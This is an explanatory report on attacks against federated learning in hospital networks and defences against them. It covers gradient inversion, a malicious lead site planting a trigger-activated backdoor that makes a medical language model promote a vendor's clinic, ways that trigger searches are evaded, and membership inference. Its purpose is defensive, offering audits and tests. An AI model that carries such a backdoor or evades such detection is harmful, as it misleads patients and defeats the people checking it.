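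Reconstructed tabular data is harder to check by eye than a reconstructed photograph, because a false row of census data may look entirely plausible. *No More Guessing* describes an attack that lets the lead site identify which rows are real. The lead site gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different threshold, which cuts the data into slices. Subtracting the rescaled gradients of neighbouring neurons leaves only the records in the slice between their thresholds. In the next round, the lead site cuts each occupied slice more finely.

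The lead site checks whether it has separated the records by changing the final layer's weights between rounds, which changes how much each record contributes. Suppose a slice contains two records that are mixed 5 to 3 in one round and 4 to 7 in the next. No rescaling turns the second mixture into the first. But if the new cuts have separated the two records, the lead site can scale each one and add them to rebuild the old mixture exactly. It tests whether the old total is a combination of the new ones, and accepts the records if it is.

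In the main experiment, the lead site recovered all 2,048 of a participant's Californian census records in 11 rounds and had verified them by round 12. It could also work out the income the model was meant to predict. An older attack took 20 rounds. After four rounds, it had nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to tell them apart. The new attack requires the same participant to return with the same data round after round. Phones rarely do this, but hospitals do, and the brain tumour federation ran for 73 rounds.

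Updates to large language models leak data in a different way. Organisations often adapt an existing model to a new task by freezing its weights and training small matrices added to them, a method called LoRA. In a layer with 768 inputs and outputs, two added matrices of rank 4 contain 6,144 numbers, about 1% as many as the original weights. Participants send gradients only for the added matrices. This limits DAGER, an older passive attack, which works only when the batch contains no more tokens (words or pieces of words) than the rank, usually between 1 and 64.

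*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) shows that a malicious lead site can recover text from updates even when the added matrices have a small rank. The lead site supplies both the pretrained model and the starting values of the added matrices. It designs the model to carry each token through almost unchanged and sets the added matrices so that a single token dominates the gradient of each column. With rank 4, each block of the model then reveals four tokens, so four blocks reveal a 16-token text. For three of the four language models tested, the recovered texts scored a perfect 1.0 on a standard measure of overlap with the originals. The attack recovered 98–100% of the tokens in batches of eight texts and 42–52% in batches of 64. It was less successful on longer texts.

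Sami and colleagues do not try to preserve the altered model's accuracy, and it is useless for its official task. They point out that the attack takes a single round, so the lead site may already have the data by the time someone notices the poor performance. Obtaining the pretrained model from an independent publisher, and checking that the file is genuine, would remove a central part of the attack.

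*FedCVESA* (Li, Zhang and Luo, 2026) describes an attack in which the participants' own training writes their records into the model, so the lead site needs no inversion. The attack assumes that the lead site can change the error formula that chosen participants minimise. It adds a term that makes certain weights correlate with the pixel values of a private image. When the lead site combines the updates, it copies those weights from the chosen participant and averages the rest. It can then read the images from the global model.

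In simulations with ten participants and 100 rounds, the lead site took one image from each of five participants. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the lowest average relative error of the reconstructions was about 5%. The model's accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 81.2% at every attack strength tested. When the lead site took 50 images from each of the ten participants, the error rose to 16% and accuracy was 80.9%. Those 500 images occupied about 14% of the model's weights.

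Li and colleagues call this a proof of concept. A lead site with this much control over the training program could try to send the images directly to itself. *FedCVESA* shows that it could also hide them in an update of normal size and format, which a hospital's network monitoring would probably let through. If the lead site released the final model, the images would still be in it.

### Do laboratory conditions flatter the attacks?

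Critics argue that these attacks depend on unrealistically small batches, simple models and knowledge that a lead site would not have. Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, conclude that gradient inversion poses "limited threats" in practical systems, but Fan, Wang and colleagues, in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, argue that reconstruction works under realistic settings. Gong and colleagues tested Fan and colleagues' passive attack alongside their own. On ImageNet, Fan and colleagues' attack produced reconstructions with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 19 decibels at batch sizes of 32 and 64, which means a typical pixel error of roughly a tenth of the full range. At a batch size of 256, it recovered nothing recognisable.

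Valadi and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for the sceptics. In their tests, a passive lead site received updates based on a single image each, knew the correct label and used attack settings chosen through an extensive search. Even so, it recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five modern ImageNet models, Swin-T. The others yielded blurred colours or noise. The attack also failed on three models that locate objects in photographs, so long as participants trained them in the usual way.

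Small differences in design could determine whether an attack recovered images. The team attacked two versions of ResNet18 that had the same depth and width but applied normalisation at different points. It recovered recognisable images from one and nothing meaningful from the other. A reviewer therefore cannot judge a model's exposure from its name or size.

The study leaves out three things that matter to a hospital: malicious lead sites, direct calculation of the kind that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use, and attackers with a separate model of what the private images look like. Valadi and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used such a model to reconstruct full-size images from a vision transformer. They suggest that the server in a privacy-sensitive network may lack the data to build such a model. But a research hospital that leads a network on brain scans usually has brain scans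 of its own. Five of the seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, a company that develops federated learning software, though others can check their methods.

The table compares the main studies on the points in dispute.

| Study and lead site | Batch and main result | Local training | Model | Knowledge or control needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues, passive | 1 image; mostly failed | One step | Modern image models | Correct labels |
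| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, passive | Up to 128 images; 94–100% recovered | One step | Two fully connected layers | Batch size |
| Boenisch and colleagues, malicious | 100 records; over half recovered | One step; several also tested | Small networks with a fully connected layer | One batch of similar data |
| Gong and colleagues, malicious | 256 images; average of 41.6 decibels on ImageNet | One step; several tested only at batch size 8 | Four layers | How participants scale their inputs |
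| *No More Guessing*, malicious | 2,048 rows; all recovered | One step; up to five epochs also tested | Three fully connected layers | Range of each input; repeated rounds |
| Sami and colleagues, malicious | 64 short texts; 42–52% of tokens | One step | Language models such as BERT; vision transformers also tested | Control of the pretrained model |
| Li and colleagues, malicious | 1 to 50 chosen images per participant | One or ten epochs | Small image networks and ResNet18 | Control of the training program |

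The objection that large batches prevent recovery holds for passive searches but not for the other attacks. A passive lead site can recover every example in a batch of 128 if the first layer is fully connected, and a malicious one can recover much larger batches.

Local training is a better defence, but most of the headline results come from experiments without it. *No More Guessing* measured its effect on a participant with 1,024 records. The lead site recovered about 804 of them after 30 rounds when the participant trained for one epoch in batches of 512, which takes two steps. It recovered about 259 when the participant trained for five epochs in batches of 128, which takes 40 steps. Smaller batches protected the participant better in this experiment because they meant more steps. A quarter of the records is still a serious leak, but the experiment's small learning rate probably helped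 the attacker by keeping the weights close to their starting values. Extra local steps do not weaken *FedCVESA*, which uses them to store the images.

The two passive studies have compatible findings on architecture. Valadi and colleagues tested deep models whose early layers blend the pixels, while Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested a network that multiplies each pixel directly by a weight. A modern architecture offers less protection against a malicious lead site. Sami and colleagues also recovered close copies of small photographs from vision transformers by altering the weights. None of the studies in the table attacked a model that outlines tumours in three-dimensional scans.

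Newer attacks require less knowledge of the data. Trap weights required a batch of similar records, but *ARES* and *No More Guessing* need only basic facts about how participants scale their inputs. A lead site that designs the task and prepares the data instructions would already know these facts.

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the country's data protection authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. Valadi and colleagues use the case to warn against abandoning useful work because of a poor understanding of the risk. But the Swedish model used tabular data, for which the evidence of leakage is strongest, and Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that their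 findings on images may not carry over.

Recognisable reconstructions look unlikely when the lead site is honest and hospitals train a large modern image model for many local steps before sending an update. A hospital that sends single-batch gradients from a tabular model with a fully connected first layer should assume that the lead site can recover the records. If the lead site may be malicious, the published results do not justify relying on batch size or architecture for protection.

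### Testing a network's own model before using real data

Because exposure varies so much with design, a network should test its own model and training plan. The test can use public or synthetic records, and someone other than the lead site's team should run it.

1. State whether the test assumes a passive lead site, a malicious one that can alter only the weights, or one that also controls the training program. If the network will hide individual updates, test first without that protection to learn what would happen if it failed.

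2. Prepare stand-in records with the same format, scaling and range of values as the real ones. Include rare cases, since unusual records may leak first. Copy the size of the smallest participant as well as the typical one. The smallest site in the brain tumour competition has four training cases, so its whole update depends on four patients.

3. Run the real training program on these records and save everything it sends. That includes normalisation averages, case counts and performance figures as well as weights. Save the updates from the first round and from several later ones.

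4. Check that the attack works on an easy target, such as one record and a fully connected first layer. If it fails there, the test is faulty, and a failure on the real model would mean nothing. Calculate in double precision. Valadi and colleagues found one model whose leak disappeared at the usual precision, because the differences that guided the search were around one ten-billionth.

5. Test the passive lead site. For any fully connected layer that receives raw records, divide the gradients and then try the subtraction method. For other models, Valadi and colleagues offer a cheaper check before a full search. The tester moves in small steps from random noise to the true record and, at a sample of these steps, compares the move with ten random moves of the same length. If random moves often improve the match more, the gradient gives the search no useful direction. In their experiments,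 no model that showed this pattern was recoverable. The opposite result is only a warning, since two models gave a clear direction and still resisted. The check takes about 4,000 calculations of the gradient, roughly a tenth of the work of one full attack.

6. Test the malicious lead site by letting the tester replace the weights but not the architecture. For a language model, include the pretrained weights if the lead site will supply them. Several of the research teams have published their code, which saves the tester from writing each attack from scratch. An attack like *FedCVESA* requires a review of the training program instead, because the updates may look normal.

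7. Score each record separately and report the worst results. For tables, count exact matches and false rows. For images, *Dealing Doubt* warns that pixel-by-pixel measures can miss meaningful leakage, and describes a measure that asks whether a reconstruction is close enough to pick out its original from a large set. Compare every score with a guess made without the update, such as the average record.

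8. Agree beforehand what counts as a failure. For medical data, one recognisable patient would be a reasonable limit. If the tester recovers none of 300 independent records, the true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence.

If the model fails the test, the network can increase local training, stop sending normalisation averages, replace an exposed first layer, hide individual updates or add noise. Each change needs a new test, because partial measures may do little. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), which attacks vision transformers with small added matrices, found that strong noise greatly reduced what the attacker recovered, but its attack still outperformed an older one under mild noise. Against *ARES*, noise that lowered reconstruction quality to about 20 decibels left images with a typical error of about a tenth of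 the full pixel range, and more noise significantly reduced the model's accuracy.

A passing result applies only to the model, training plan and attacks in the test. The network should repeat the test when the lead site changes the architecture or the training program, when a much smaller participant joins, or when researchers publish a stronger attack on the same type of model.

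## Detecting a lead site that alters or misuses the model

A lead site can harm a network without recovering any records, because it also produces the model. It can plant a backdoor, leave some participants out of the average, give participants a weaker model than the one it keeps, or use the model in ways they never agreed to.

### A backdoor planted before release

Early work on backdoors in federated learning studied attacks by dishonest participants, whose influence shrinks when the lead site averages the updates. In *DABS*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) described what they believed was the first such attack by the lead site. They simulated 100 participants training an image classifier. The lead site used unrelated public pictures to train a network one neuron wide to react to a small white patch, then swapped it into the global model every ten rounds. When participants held different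 kinds of images, the patch triggered the backdoor every time in the final model, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 0.2 percentage points. When a participant made the same swap in its own updates, the patch worked 84% of the time and accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

Unlike a backdoored classifier, which only has to give a wrong label, a backdoored language model has to write a convincing answer. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, studied models that answer medical, mental health and legal questions. In their attack, the lead site averages the updates honestly throughout training but stores them, then alters the final model before releasing it. The lead site knows the general subject but has no access to the participants' data, and it may be working with a vendor. The medical model answers normally until a user also asks it to suggest a clinic, and then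 it includes the vendor's clinic in its advice.

Zhu and colleagues call this lead site "protocol-compliant". The term is accurate only if the protocol has no rule about changing the model after the last averaging step, so a network should add such a rule.

The team first compared three kinds of text that the lead site could use to plant the backdoor. Four participants had trained a model with 8 billion parameters, and its answers to ordinary medical questions scored 7.7 out of 10. The lead site then trained it further on 200 question-and-answer pairs, a tenth of which contained the trigger.

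| Source of the 200 pairs | How often the trigger worked | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written by another language model | 93% | 4.7 |
| Public data from the same field | 32% | 5.8 |
| The participants' own data | 95% | 7.5 |

Only the participants' data produced a reliable backdoor in a model that still seemed to work normally. The public data might have worked better if more of the examples had contained the trigger, since the team put it in 80% of the examples in one later experiment.

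The lead site doesn't have the participants' data, but it has their updates. The attack uses these in three stages:

1. The lead site applies a form of gradient inversion to some of the updates. This recovers many of the words in the training text, though not their order.
2. Another language model turns these words into plausible questions and answers, each in a plain version and a version with the advertisement.
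3. The lead site trains the final model on a mixture of both versions and releases it.

A loss of privacy leads to a loss of integrity here because the updates reveal what the participants' data look like, which the lead site needs to know to hide its changes. Secure aggregation failed to stop the attack because the lead site doesn't need anyone's exact record. The combined update still contained enough of the same words for the trigger to work 98–100% of the time. Light noise also failed, and it cut the score on ordinary medical questions from 7.7 to 3.7 even without an attack. A hospital that both leads a network and trains in it may be able to skip the first stage, because it has similar records of its own.

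With 20% of the updates reconstructed, the trigger worked 95–100% of the time on all four main datasets when participants trained every weight of a Llama model. With 5%, it worked 90–100% of the time in the settings tested, and with 2%, 64–100%. The attack was weaker on a Qwen model with all weights trained, where it succeeded 75–85% of the time on three of the four datasets, and on Llama with smaller added matrices, where it succeeded 72–75% of the time. In a representative run, the attack added about an hour and a half of computing to the nine minutes that averaging took.

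### Why the last step is the weak point

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues trained a poisoned medical model on a participant's clean data, using five question-and-answer pairs per step. The trigger's success rate fell from 95% to 80% after 20 steps, 42% after 40 and 8% after 100. Later rounds would similarly weaken a backdoor planted halfway through a project, but the lead site could plant one after the last average, when no training remains. Adding another round doesn't solve this, because the lead site computes that round's average too.

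An attacker who waits until the end can lower the model's accuracy. When Sun and colleagues planted their white-patch backdoor once, at the end, accuracy fell by 3.3 points if participants held similar images and by 0.3 points if they held different images. Planting it repeatedly lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when the images were similar. Zhu and colleagues largely avoided the problem by training on realistic text. Their poisoned Llama model scored 7.0–7.4 on ordinary questions from the main medical dataset, compared with 7.7 for the clean model, and did at least as well as the clean model on the other three datasets.

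### Leaving participants out

If a lead site drops a hospital's updates or gives them almost no weight, the model will serve that hospital's patients less well. The lead site may do this to favour its own patients or, as Kasyap and colleagues point out, to amplify the updates of participants it is colluding with. It can also skew the model by choosing who takes part before a training round starts. *Lotto* (2024) warns that a malicious server can fill a round with participants it controls.

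Deliberate omission is hard to prove because sites also get left out for innocent reasons. A slow connection may cause a site to miss rounds, and a defence against poisoning may reject an unusual but honest hospital. A fixed rule for choosing participants leaves the lead site fewer innocent explanations for an omission. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks*, each aggregator must include the participants it has used least often so far.

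The lead site can also send different averages to different participants. El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2025), in *Poison to Detect*, simulated a server that sends most participants the honest average but sends its target only the target's own update. The target unknowingly trains alone, and its model increasingly memorises its own data, which makes membership inference easier. On a set of pathology images, the membership inference attack's score rose from 0.75 to 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

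### Weaker copies and unauthorised use

Researchers have already designed methods that give participants models of different quality to reward them for contributing. *Towards Fair and Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Models* (2019) describes its scheme as the first of this kind. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) refines how to calculate the model quality each party deserves.

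In a hospital network, such a scheme would give a small hospital's patients a worse model because their hospital had fewer records. It would also give a dishonest lead site a plausible excuse for handing out weak copies. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi, 2025) found 26 papers on this kind of fairness, only one of which ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application.

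A lead site can keep the best model for itself without a formal scheme, by releasing an early checkpoint and keeping a later one. It can also sell a copy to a company. The participants may learn of the sale only when the copy turns up elsewhere, and they would then have to show where it came from.

Watermarks, which are hidden marks that a model's owner can later reveal, can help detect a lead site that alters or misuses the model. According to *When Federated Learning meets Watermarking* (2023), the lead site, the participants or both can add one. In *FLClear*, by Gu, Sun and colleagues (2025), each participant chooses a recognisable picture and a secret list of numbers, then trains its copy of the model so that feeding the numbers through it in reverse produces the picture. The recovered pictures scored above 0.9 for similarity, where 1 means identical, and the marks survived later training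 and the removal of some weights.

This evidence is weaker against a lead site than against a thief. Gu and colleagues assume the attacker cannot see any participant's own model, but an ordinary lead site receives all of them. The owner also needs the suspect model's weights, so the test would not work on a model the lead site sells only as an online service. Even a clear watermark proves only that a hospital helped train the model. Whether the lead site was allowed to sell it depends on the contract.

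### Checks that participants can run

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | Different models sent to different participants | A bad model sent to everyone; a better model the lead site keeps |
| Recomputing the average | Omission, changed weighting, changes after the last round | Poisoned updates; false case counts |
| Measuring the last change | A large alteration before release | An alteration kept small on purpose |
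| Marking one's own update | An average built from only a few sites | Most cases with several targets |
| Testing on private data | A clearly worse model | Backdoors; small losses |
| Comparing scores by site | A site that the model serves badly | The reason for the low score |
| Searching for triggers | Some backdoors, mainly simple ones | Backdoors designed to evade the search |

Hospitals can check that they all received the same model by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if even one weight changes. They can do this by phone after each round and again on release, and they should do so directly, not through the lead site. *Flamingo* (2023) describes a way to automate the check in networks with secure aggregation. Participants mix the hash into the random numbers that hide their updates, so the numbers cancel out only if everyone received the same model. A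 mismatch doesn't prove misconduct, since the lead site may mark each participant's copy differently to trace leaks, as in *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025).

Recomputing the average is the most direct test. In the three-hospital example, anyone with all the updates and case counts could tell that the lead site had left out hospital C. The same calculation on the last round would expose a backdoor added afterwards, provided that the lead site is meant to release the plain average. Small differences from rounding are normal. But whoever runs the check sees the same updates as the lead site, so hospitals may prefer to give the job to an auditor. Cryptographic proofs of correct aggregation can avoid this disclosure.

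Even when the updates must stay private, a participant can measure how much the model changed in the last step. Zhu and colleagues compared the first and last five layers of successive models and found that their backdoor changed these layers 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as a normal round did. They concede that an attacker could keep the change small or make earlier changes look larger. El Mestari and colleagues add that distances between models become unreliable when the server uses an optimiser that adapts its steps to earlier rounds.

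El Mestari and colleagues propose that a participant mark its own update and measure how much of the mark comes back. The participant can mislabel a few training cases, plant a harmless trigger or add a secret pattern of small numbers to the weights. With five equal sites, honest averaging returns the number pattern at a fifth of its strength. If the server instead returns the participant's own model, the pattern comes back at full strength, five times the expected level. The sign of tampering is weaker when the server targets several sites. With three targets among seven sites, the pattern rises only from a seventh to a third of its strength, or 2.3 times. It is also weaker for large sites. Hospital C supplies 60% of the average, so its pattern could rise only from 0.6 to 1.

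The results fit this arithmetic. With one target among five sites, all three marks raised an alarm within two rounds on all five datasets. With three among seven, the number pattern worked on only one dataset, and only after eight rounds. Early alarms were not always reliable, as the accuracy of the mislabelling test ranged from 52% to 100% across datasets even with one target. One participant running these tests had a negligible effect on the model, but when ten of 20 mislabelled more of their cases, the model's accuracy fell by about two points. Hospitals should agree on such tests beforehand, since the tests look just like poisoning.

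A hospital can detect a weak model by testing it on private data, but these tests are almost useless for finding a backdoor, which doesn't affect performance on ordinary cases. The hospital also needs many test cases. If a model is right on 90 out of 100, its true accuracy could be about six points higher or lower, so the hospital could easily miss that the model had been made three points less accurate.

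Comparing scores across sites shows which sites get poor results, but not why. A low score might mean that the lead site left the hospital out, or that the hospital has an unusual scanner. In the brain tumour federation, one low score came from faulty annotations. Hospitals can help separate these causes by swapping models. If hospital A's copy does better than hospital B's on B's own patients, the copies differ in quality. If the lead site publishes results on a public test set, a participant can make a similar comparison by running the model it received on the same test set.

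### Searching for a trigger

Trigger searches work best on small models and simple triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect language model with a trusted earlier version and looks for words that the changed weights respond to unusually strongly. The method identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. It needs the trusted version and about five clean models trained from it. In a federated network, an earlier global model might serve as the trusted version, and the hospitals' local versions as the clean models.

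An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight models to hide the telltale signal, and the search failed on all eight, even though their triggers still worked every time. Khilar also reports that the method works least well on triggers made of common words, which would include a request for a clinic.

Other searches run the model, and the best of these that Khilar cites found 36 of 41 backdoors with no false alarms. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind one scanner, which samples a model's unprompted output to see whether it repeats a memorised trigger. The backdoor in this test responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase, and only one of 512 samples was related to it.

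Detection also has mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that a malicious trainer can build a classifier with a backdoor that no efficient test will find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of networks, even someone with all the weights cannot reliably tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Khilar points out that these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, and that backdoors planted by further training may be easier to find. But a lead site that supplies the starting weights and releases the final model could use either method.

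A hospital can also weaken a backdoor without finding it, by training the released model on its own data before using it. In Zhu and colleagues' test, 100 steps of this training used 500 question-and-answer pairs, which many hospitals could supply. However, the attacker in that test had not tried to make the backdoor survive further training. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which further training itself activates the backdoor, so a hospital should repeat its tests after training the model.

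## Preventing exposure by a careless lead site

A lead site with no motive to plant a backdoor can still be careless, so a hospital cannot rule out carelessness by establishing that the site is honest. Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (2026), consider a malicious individual unlikely in an academic medical centre and worry more about partnerships with outside organisations, but they still want hospitals to protect and monitor the server.

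### From an update's arrival to its deletion

The server has to decode hospital A's update before it can read the numbers. If nobody has patched the decoding software, a specially made message may let its sender take over the server during decoding.

The server also keeps a log. For a pilot project, GovTech wants the log to show at least who took part, when each round started and ended, which configuration and privacy protections were in use, which sites dropped out and where the checkpoints went. Logs tend to end up holding more than this. For example, a developer looking for a fault may set the server to record whole updates or failed messages, then forget to turn this off.

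Summary figures can expose a patient too. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 20 patients and reports an average error of 0.20. It then adds one patient, tests the same model again and reports 0.24. Anyone who reads both entries can calculate the new patient's own error:

$$21\times0.24-20\times0.20=1.04$$

GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management*, another part of the same guide, recommends checking whether reported metrics reveal anything about very small groups. Logs that nobody can edit protect evidence from tampering, but nobody can remove an update logged by mistake. The lead site should therefore log a hash of each update instead of the update itself.

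A server that averages updates needs each one only briefly. It can multiply the update by the hospital's share, add the result to a running total and delete the update. To compute a median or run Krum, the server needs all the updates together, but only until the round ends. Many servers may keep updates longer simply because storage is cheap. An update with 11 million weights takes up about 44 megabytes, so three hospitals would produce less than 10 gigabytes over 73 rounds. An intruder who finds that archive years later could try gradient inversion on every update, using whatever methods exist by then.

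An auditor needs the updates to recompute the average, but the lead site does not have to store them. Each hospital can keep its own updates while the lead site keeps only the hashes. The auditor then collects the files from the hospitals and checks them against the hashes. AEPD's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, the European Union guidance cited earlier, describes an advantage of federated learning: one breach is very unlikely to affect all the training data, because there is no central store. A lead site that archives every update gives up part of that advantage.

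If several administrators share one account, the log cannot show who copied a file. Default accounts are worse. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-54445*, vantage6, an open-source program for federated research, came with a default user whose password was the same as its user name. GitLab's *GHSA-fgmc-2hqj-86v4* (2026) warns that administrators may forget to change the password. Version 5.0.0 fixed the problem. AKAOMA's *vantage6 CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* lists two older faults that would matter whenever someone changed jobs. Before version 3.8.0, tokens for renewing a login never expired, and users whom an administrator moved to another organisation kept their old permissions.

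Privacy settings can fail without anyone noticing, because training carries on as usual. Before version 4.2.0, vantage6 did not check that the input to an encrypted project was encrypted, so a user could accidentally store sensitive data in readable form. Secure aggregation could also fail unnoticed if an engineer turned it off to trace a fault. The change would appear in the log, but only after the updates had gone out. It is safer if each hospital's software sends nothing while the agreed protection is off.

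Checkpoints often end up in shared cloud folders, where one wrong permission can make them public. An outsider who finds two successive checkpoints can compare them, as a curious participant can. Deletion may also be incomplete. Before version 4.0.0, vantage6 could delete a project but keep its tasks. If a new project later received the same identification number, its users could sometimes see the old results. On any system, backups can also retain deleted data. A lead site cannot prove that no copy of an update survives, but it can show that its deletion process covers backups.

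### How a fault at the server can reach participants

A flaw in vantage6 shows why hospitals should care about the security of a server that holds none of their records. Each hospital runs a program called a node, which receives tasks from the server and runs them where the hospital's data is stored. The hospital can give its node a list of approved algorithms. A task can create further tasks, each with a label that refers to the original.

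In the affected versions, a node did not check a task against the list if the server had given the task such a label. An intruder who had taken over the server could therefore put a false label on any task and have the node run an algorithm that the hospital had never approved, which the list was meant to prevent.

AKAOMA's November 2023 entry lists version 4.1.2 as the only remedy. Because the missing check was in the node, a lead site that updated only its own server would have left the hospitals exposed. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54533* (2026) describes a second flaw, which could potentially let a malicious algorithm in any version before 5.0.0 read other algorithms' input and output files. An intruder who got one unapproved algorithm into an old node might therefore also have reached other projects' files.

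Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists three serious flaws in NVIDIA FLARE, the software behind a prototype network at the US National Cancer Institute. NVIDIA fixed them in April 2026 with version 2.7.2. One was in how the software decodes messages. Some message formats can carry instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may run those instructions as it opens the message. Pickle, a common Python format, has this weakness, and *Federated Computing* (2024), a survey of federated software, advises against using it where the parties do not trust one another. FLARE has its own format, FOBS, but a malicious FOBS message could also cause the computer to run code.

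MITRE's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) gives the FOBS flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10. An attacker with only limited access to the system could exploit it without any mistake by staff. The record does not limit the flaw to the server, so hospitals should update their own copies too. Another of the three flaws was in the user management part of FLARE's dashboard. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-100* (2026) rates it 9.8, because an attacker could exploit it without logging in.

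Patching does not help when the software is working as intended. According to NVIDIA, hospitals using FLARE's default configuration unconditionally trust outside data scientists, whose jobs contain code. NVIDIA describes an alternative in which a hospital reviews each job and adds the hashes of those it approves to a local list. The hospital's computer then runs only jobs on that list. This slows repairs, because the lead site has to wait for every hospital to approve a corrected version, but it prevents a mistake or break-in at the lead site from immediately causing a harmful program to run alongside patient records.

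### Whether a lead site has ever leaked data

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a lead site leaking or misusing participants' updates. The published software flaws show only what an attacker could have done. On April 29, 2026, the day after MITRE published the entry for the FOBS flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of it.

Incident databases can present research attacks as real breaches. OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is based on a study in which scientists attacked models they had trained on established datasets, but its AI-generated summary refers to "actual privacy breaches".

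The lack of known cases is weak evidence that leaks are rare. If 50 networks had run without a reported leak, the true share of networks with one could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence), even if every leak came to light. If only one leak in ten came to light, the share could be almost 60%. Most such leaks would be hard to notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a patient whose data came from a stored update would have no way to trace the leak to that update.

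The lack of publicly reported leaks may also mean that leaks are rare. Valadi and colleagues cite a re-evaluation in which several poisoning attacks did much less damage under realistic conditions than in the original experiments. The same may be true of attacks on stored updates, and a criminal who wants medical records can usually find easier targets. A reviewer can reasonably treat a leak as unlikely in any one year, but should not cite the lack of reports as proof that the lead site's controls work.

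### What membership inference reveals

Even if the lead site's storage is secure, releasing the model can expose patients because it carries traces of its training data. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* distinguishes input privacy, which protects the updates during training, from output privacy, which limits what the finished model reveals. A network with perfect input privacy can still release a model that exposes someone.

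The most basic attack on a finished model is membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) gave an early medical example. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has the disease.

The attack works because a model is usually more confident about cases it has trained on. The attacker trains comparison models on similar data without the target's record, then gives that record to all the models. Let $s$ be the probability that the released model gives to the correct answer, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the average and standard deviation of the same probability across the comparison models. A simple version of the test is

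$$z=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}$$

For a typical chest X-ray, the comparison models might average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the released model gives 0.96, $z$ is only 0.5, and the attacker learns almost nothing. For a patient with an unusual condition, the comparison models might average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the released model gives 0.90, $z$ is 5, which would be very unlikely unless the model had trained on that record. The typical patient is safer because the model learned the same thing from many similar patients.

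### The *Nature* study of seven clinical datasets

Earlier studies measured how well this attack worked across all patients and found it little better than guessing. Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured it patient by patient in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, June 2026). They attacked models trained on seven established medical datasets, which included images, electrocardiograms and electronic health records. One contained 21,799 electrocardiograms and another 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

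The attack failed for a large proportion of the data, but it linked some patients to a model with "near-100 percent certainty", according to TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), an account from the lead author's university. An average success rate can hide the risk to those patients. If an attacker is right half the time for 9,900 patients and always right for another 100, the overall success rate is 50.5%, close to chance.

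Patients from under-represented groups were at greater risk. Ruth Ntumba of Imperial College London, which took part in the study, reports that these groups included people with less common diseases or demographic characteristics, and people whose data the hospital had collected in an unusual way. Knolle told Physics World that under-represented minorities tended to make up a disproportionately large share of the most exposed 1%. More patients were at high risk when the models were larger and more complex.

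In a federated network, the patients of a small hospital with an unusual scanner could be more exposed than other patients. It is unknown whether this was true of the Brussels patients in the multiple sclerosis network, but an average over the whole network would not have shown it.

Georg Kaissis, one of the study's senior authors, says an attacker needs access to the model, the record in question and the means to run comparison models. Releasing the model publicly gives everyone access to it. The lead site and the other hospitals already have access and can usually run comparison models, so the record is often all they lack. They may have that too if the patient has also been treated there.

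The harm from learning that a patient was in the training data depends on what the patient's record already reveals. The brain tumour federation trained only on people with glioblastoma, but an attacker would need the patient's scan, which already shows the tumour. The researchers give the example of a model that uses routine blood results to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. Those results alone do not show that a person has cancer, but membership in the training data suggests it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that membership can also reveal where someone was treated. If a lead site had kept each hospital's updates, an attacker might find this out more easily by testing the updates one hospital at a time.

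### Before releasing a jointly trained model

TUM reports that the researchers want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before they release a model. In a federated network, the lead site does not have the patient records, so each hospital has to test its own patients. One thorough method is to repeat the training several times, with each hospital leaving out a random half of its patients each time. After 16 runs, a typical patient has been included in about eight models and left out of about eight, so the hospital can compare how the two sets of models score that patient. Sixteen full runs may be impractical, but a smaller trial would still be better than a single average across patients. The hospitals should report how many patients exceed an agreed risk limit, without sharing their names.

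*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* suggests a less strict standard for models trained on records without names. A successful attack counts as a privacy failure only if the information the attacker had to enter was specific enough to identify one person, such as a unique diagnosis. This standard separates real threats from attacks that succeed technically but expose data about someone nobody could name. However, it requires the hospitals to judge what an outsider might know.

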